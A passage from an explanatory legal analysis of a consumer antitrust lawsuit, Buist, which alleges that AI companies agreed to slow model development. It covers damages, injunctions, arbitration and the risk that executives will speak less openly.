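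Amodei's essay is hard to classify because he was addressing both governments and competitors. The companies will probably describe it as a policy proposal that other executives endorsed. The plaintiffs would have to show that the replies, together with the private talks, amounted to a commitment between the companies.

### Whether subscribers lost anything

An agreement can violate section 1 before anyone carries it out, but a private plaintiff can claim damages only for a loss that results from reduced competition. A subscriber who gets a worse product because rivals stopped competing has suffered such a loss. The plaintiffs also buy directly from the companies they are suing, and federal law generally lets only direct buyers claim damages.

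The amount of damages is much harder to prove. The plaintiffs would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged agreement, and when each new model would have come out. Developers also delay models because of failed safety tests, shortages of computing power and, in 2026, government restrictions. An economist would have to separate these delays from any that the companies had agreed on. Six days after the essay, there was probably no harm to measure.

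The plaintiffs therefore have a better chance of getting an injunction, a court order against the conduct, than damages. Antitrust law lets a private plaintiff seek an injunction against a threatened loss, but the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a mere risk of future harm is not enough for damages in federal court. The threat must still be real, and if the companies have only exchanged opinions, there is no agreement for a judge to stop.

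The damages could still be large if a slowdown did take place. If a delay cost 10 million subscribers $10 each, for example, their losses would total $100 million, and treble damages would be $300 million. Each company in an antitrust conspiracy is liable for the whole amount, and the Supreme Court held in 1981 that a company that pays cannot make the others contribute. SpaceXAI could therefore owe money to people who subscribe only to ChatGPT.

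Subscribers have had trouble with similar claims before. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that a federal judge in California had dismissed a proposed class's antitrust claim that Microsoft harmed OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. This appears to be the *Bryant* case. It is an imperfect comparison for *Buist* because the dismissed claim concerned a supplier's contract with its customer, while *Buist* concerns an alleged agreement between direct rivals, which the law treats more severely.

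The judge also refused to send the claims against Microsoft to arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case. OpenAI may have a better chance of getting arbitration, since it sells the ChatGPT subscriptions itself and its consumer terms have required individual arbitration of most disputes for years. If a court enforced those terms, the *Buist* class could lose many ChatGPT subscribers.

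### Replies and progress by December

None of the four companies had responded to the Associated Press by 19 September, the day after the filing, and they are not known to have publicly answered the allegations since. Defendants commonly stay silent, and in this case anything an executive said about the alleged agreement could be used as further evidence.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled its safety through "private self-serving agreements". His concern is about who decides how to make AI safe, but the complaint has to argue that the agreement harms consumers by slowing improvement, because antitrust law compensates customers for lost competition and not for a poor choice of regulator. The companies could point out that Rowley's warning about losing control of AI supports their case for taking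 more time.

No ruling in the case is known as of 5 December 2026. It is unclear whether the companies have moved to dismiss, which would be the usual first step, with *Twombly* as the obvious ground. Under the federal rules, a defendant that agrees to skip formal delivery of the complaint has 60 days to respond, and lawyers often agree to a longer period. It is also unclear whether other subscribers have brought similar suits, which judges often combine into one case.

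The Justice Department can file a statement of its views in a private case, but it is not known to have done so. It has little reason to help the defendants, since Trump opposes a slowdown and the administration has accused the companies of trying to keep out competitors. On 19 September, Trump said he was forming an AI task force and would appoint an "AI czar", according to Huamani, but he was not responding to the lawsuit.

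### The lawsuit and the earlier warnings about legal risk

For years, AI companies had said that antitrust law created risks for them without naming anyone who might sue, and in *Buist* four people did. The case also shows that a plaintiff needs little to start a suit. Filing in federal court costs a few hundred dollars, and the plaintiffs drew their evidence from executives' statements and the press. Their decision to sue is almost no evidence of whether they will win.

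A ruling would be more informative, but its meaning would depend on the grounds. If the judge dismissed the case because the companies had not made an agreement, executives could more confidently support a slowdown in public, but they would not learn whether they could lawfully agree to one. If the judge decided that an agreed slowdown falls under the per se rule, that would strongly support the companies that asked for an exemption.

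The lawsuit gives little support to earlier claims that antitrust law hinders cooperation on safety standards and information sharing. The plaintiffs object to an agreement on the pace of development. They have not sued over the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of vulnerability reports or the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models.

Amodei's worry about safety conversations looks more justified than it did on 12 September, because within three days of Lehane's disclosure the plaintiffs were using it as evidence of a conspiracy.

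The case also gives executives a reason to be less open. Amodei's mention of a waiver and Lehane's account of the talks are among the plaintiffs' most useful evidence, and a cautious lawyer would have advised both men not to make those statements. If executives follow that advice, lawmakers considering an exemption will know less about what the companies are doing together. Secrecy would also be risky for the companies, because a plaintiff who gets past a motion to dismiss can demand their emails, and a hidden meeting tends to look worse to a jury than an announced one.

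If the plaintiffs win, the court could restrict speech more directly. A judge who found an illegal agreement among the AI companies might issue an order like the one against the engineers' society, forbidding them from jointly endorsing a slower pace. Each company would presumably remain free to ask Congress for a law.

The executives have kept speaking publicly since the lawsuit was filed. Amodei published his second essay, and Altman was still calling for limits on AI around the start of December. Amodei may have left antitrust relief out of his five principles on legal advice, but he could equally have concluded that a legal speed limit would work better than an agreement between companies.
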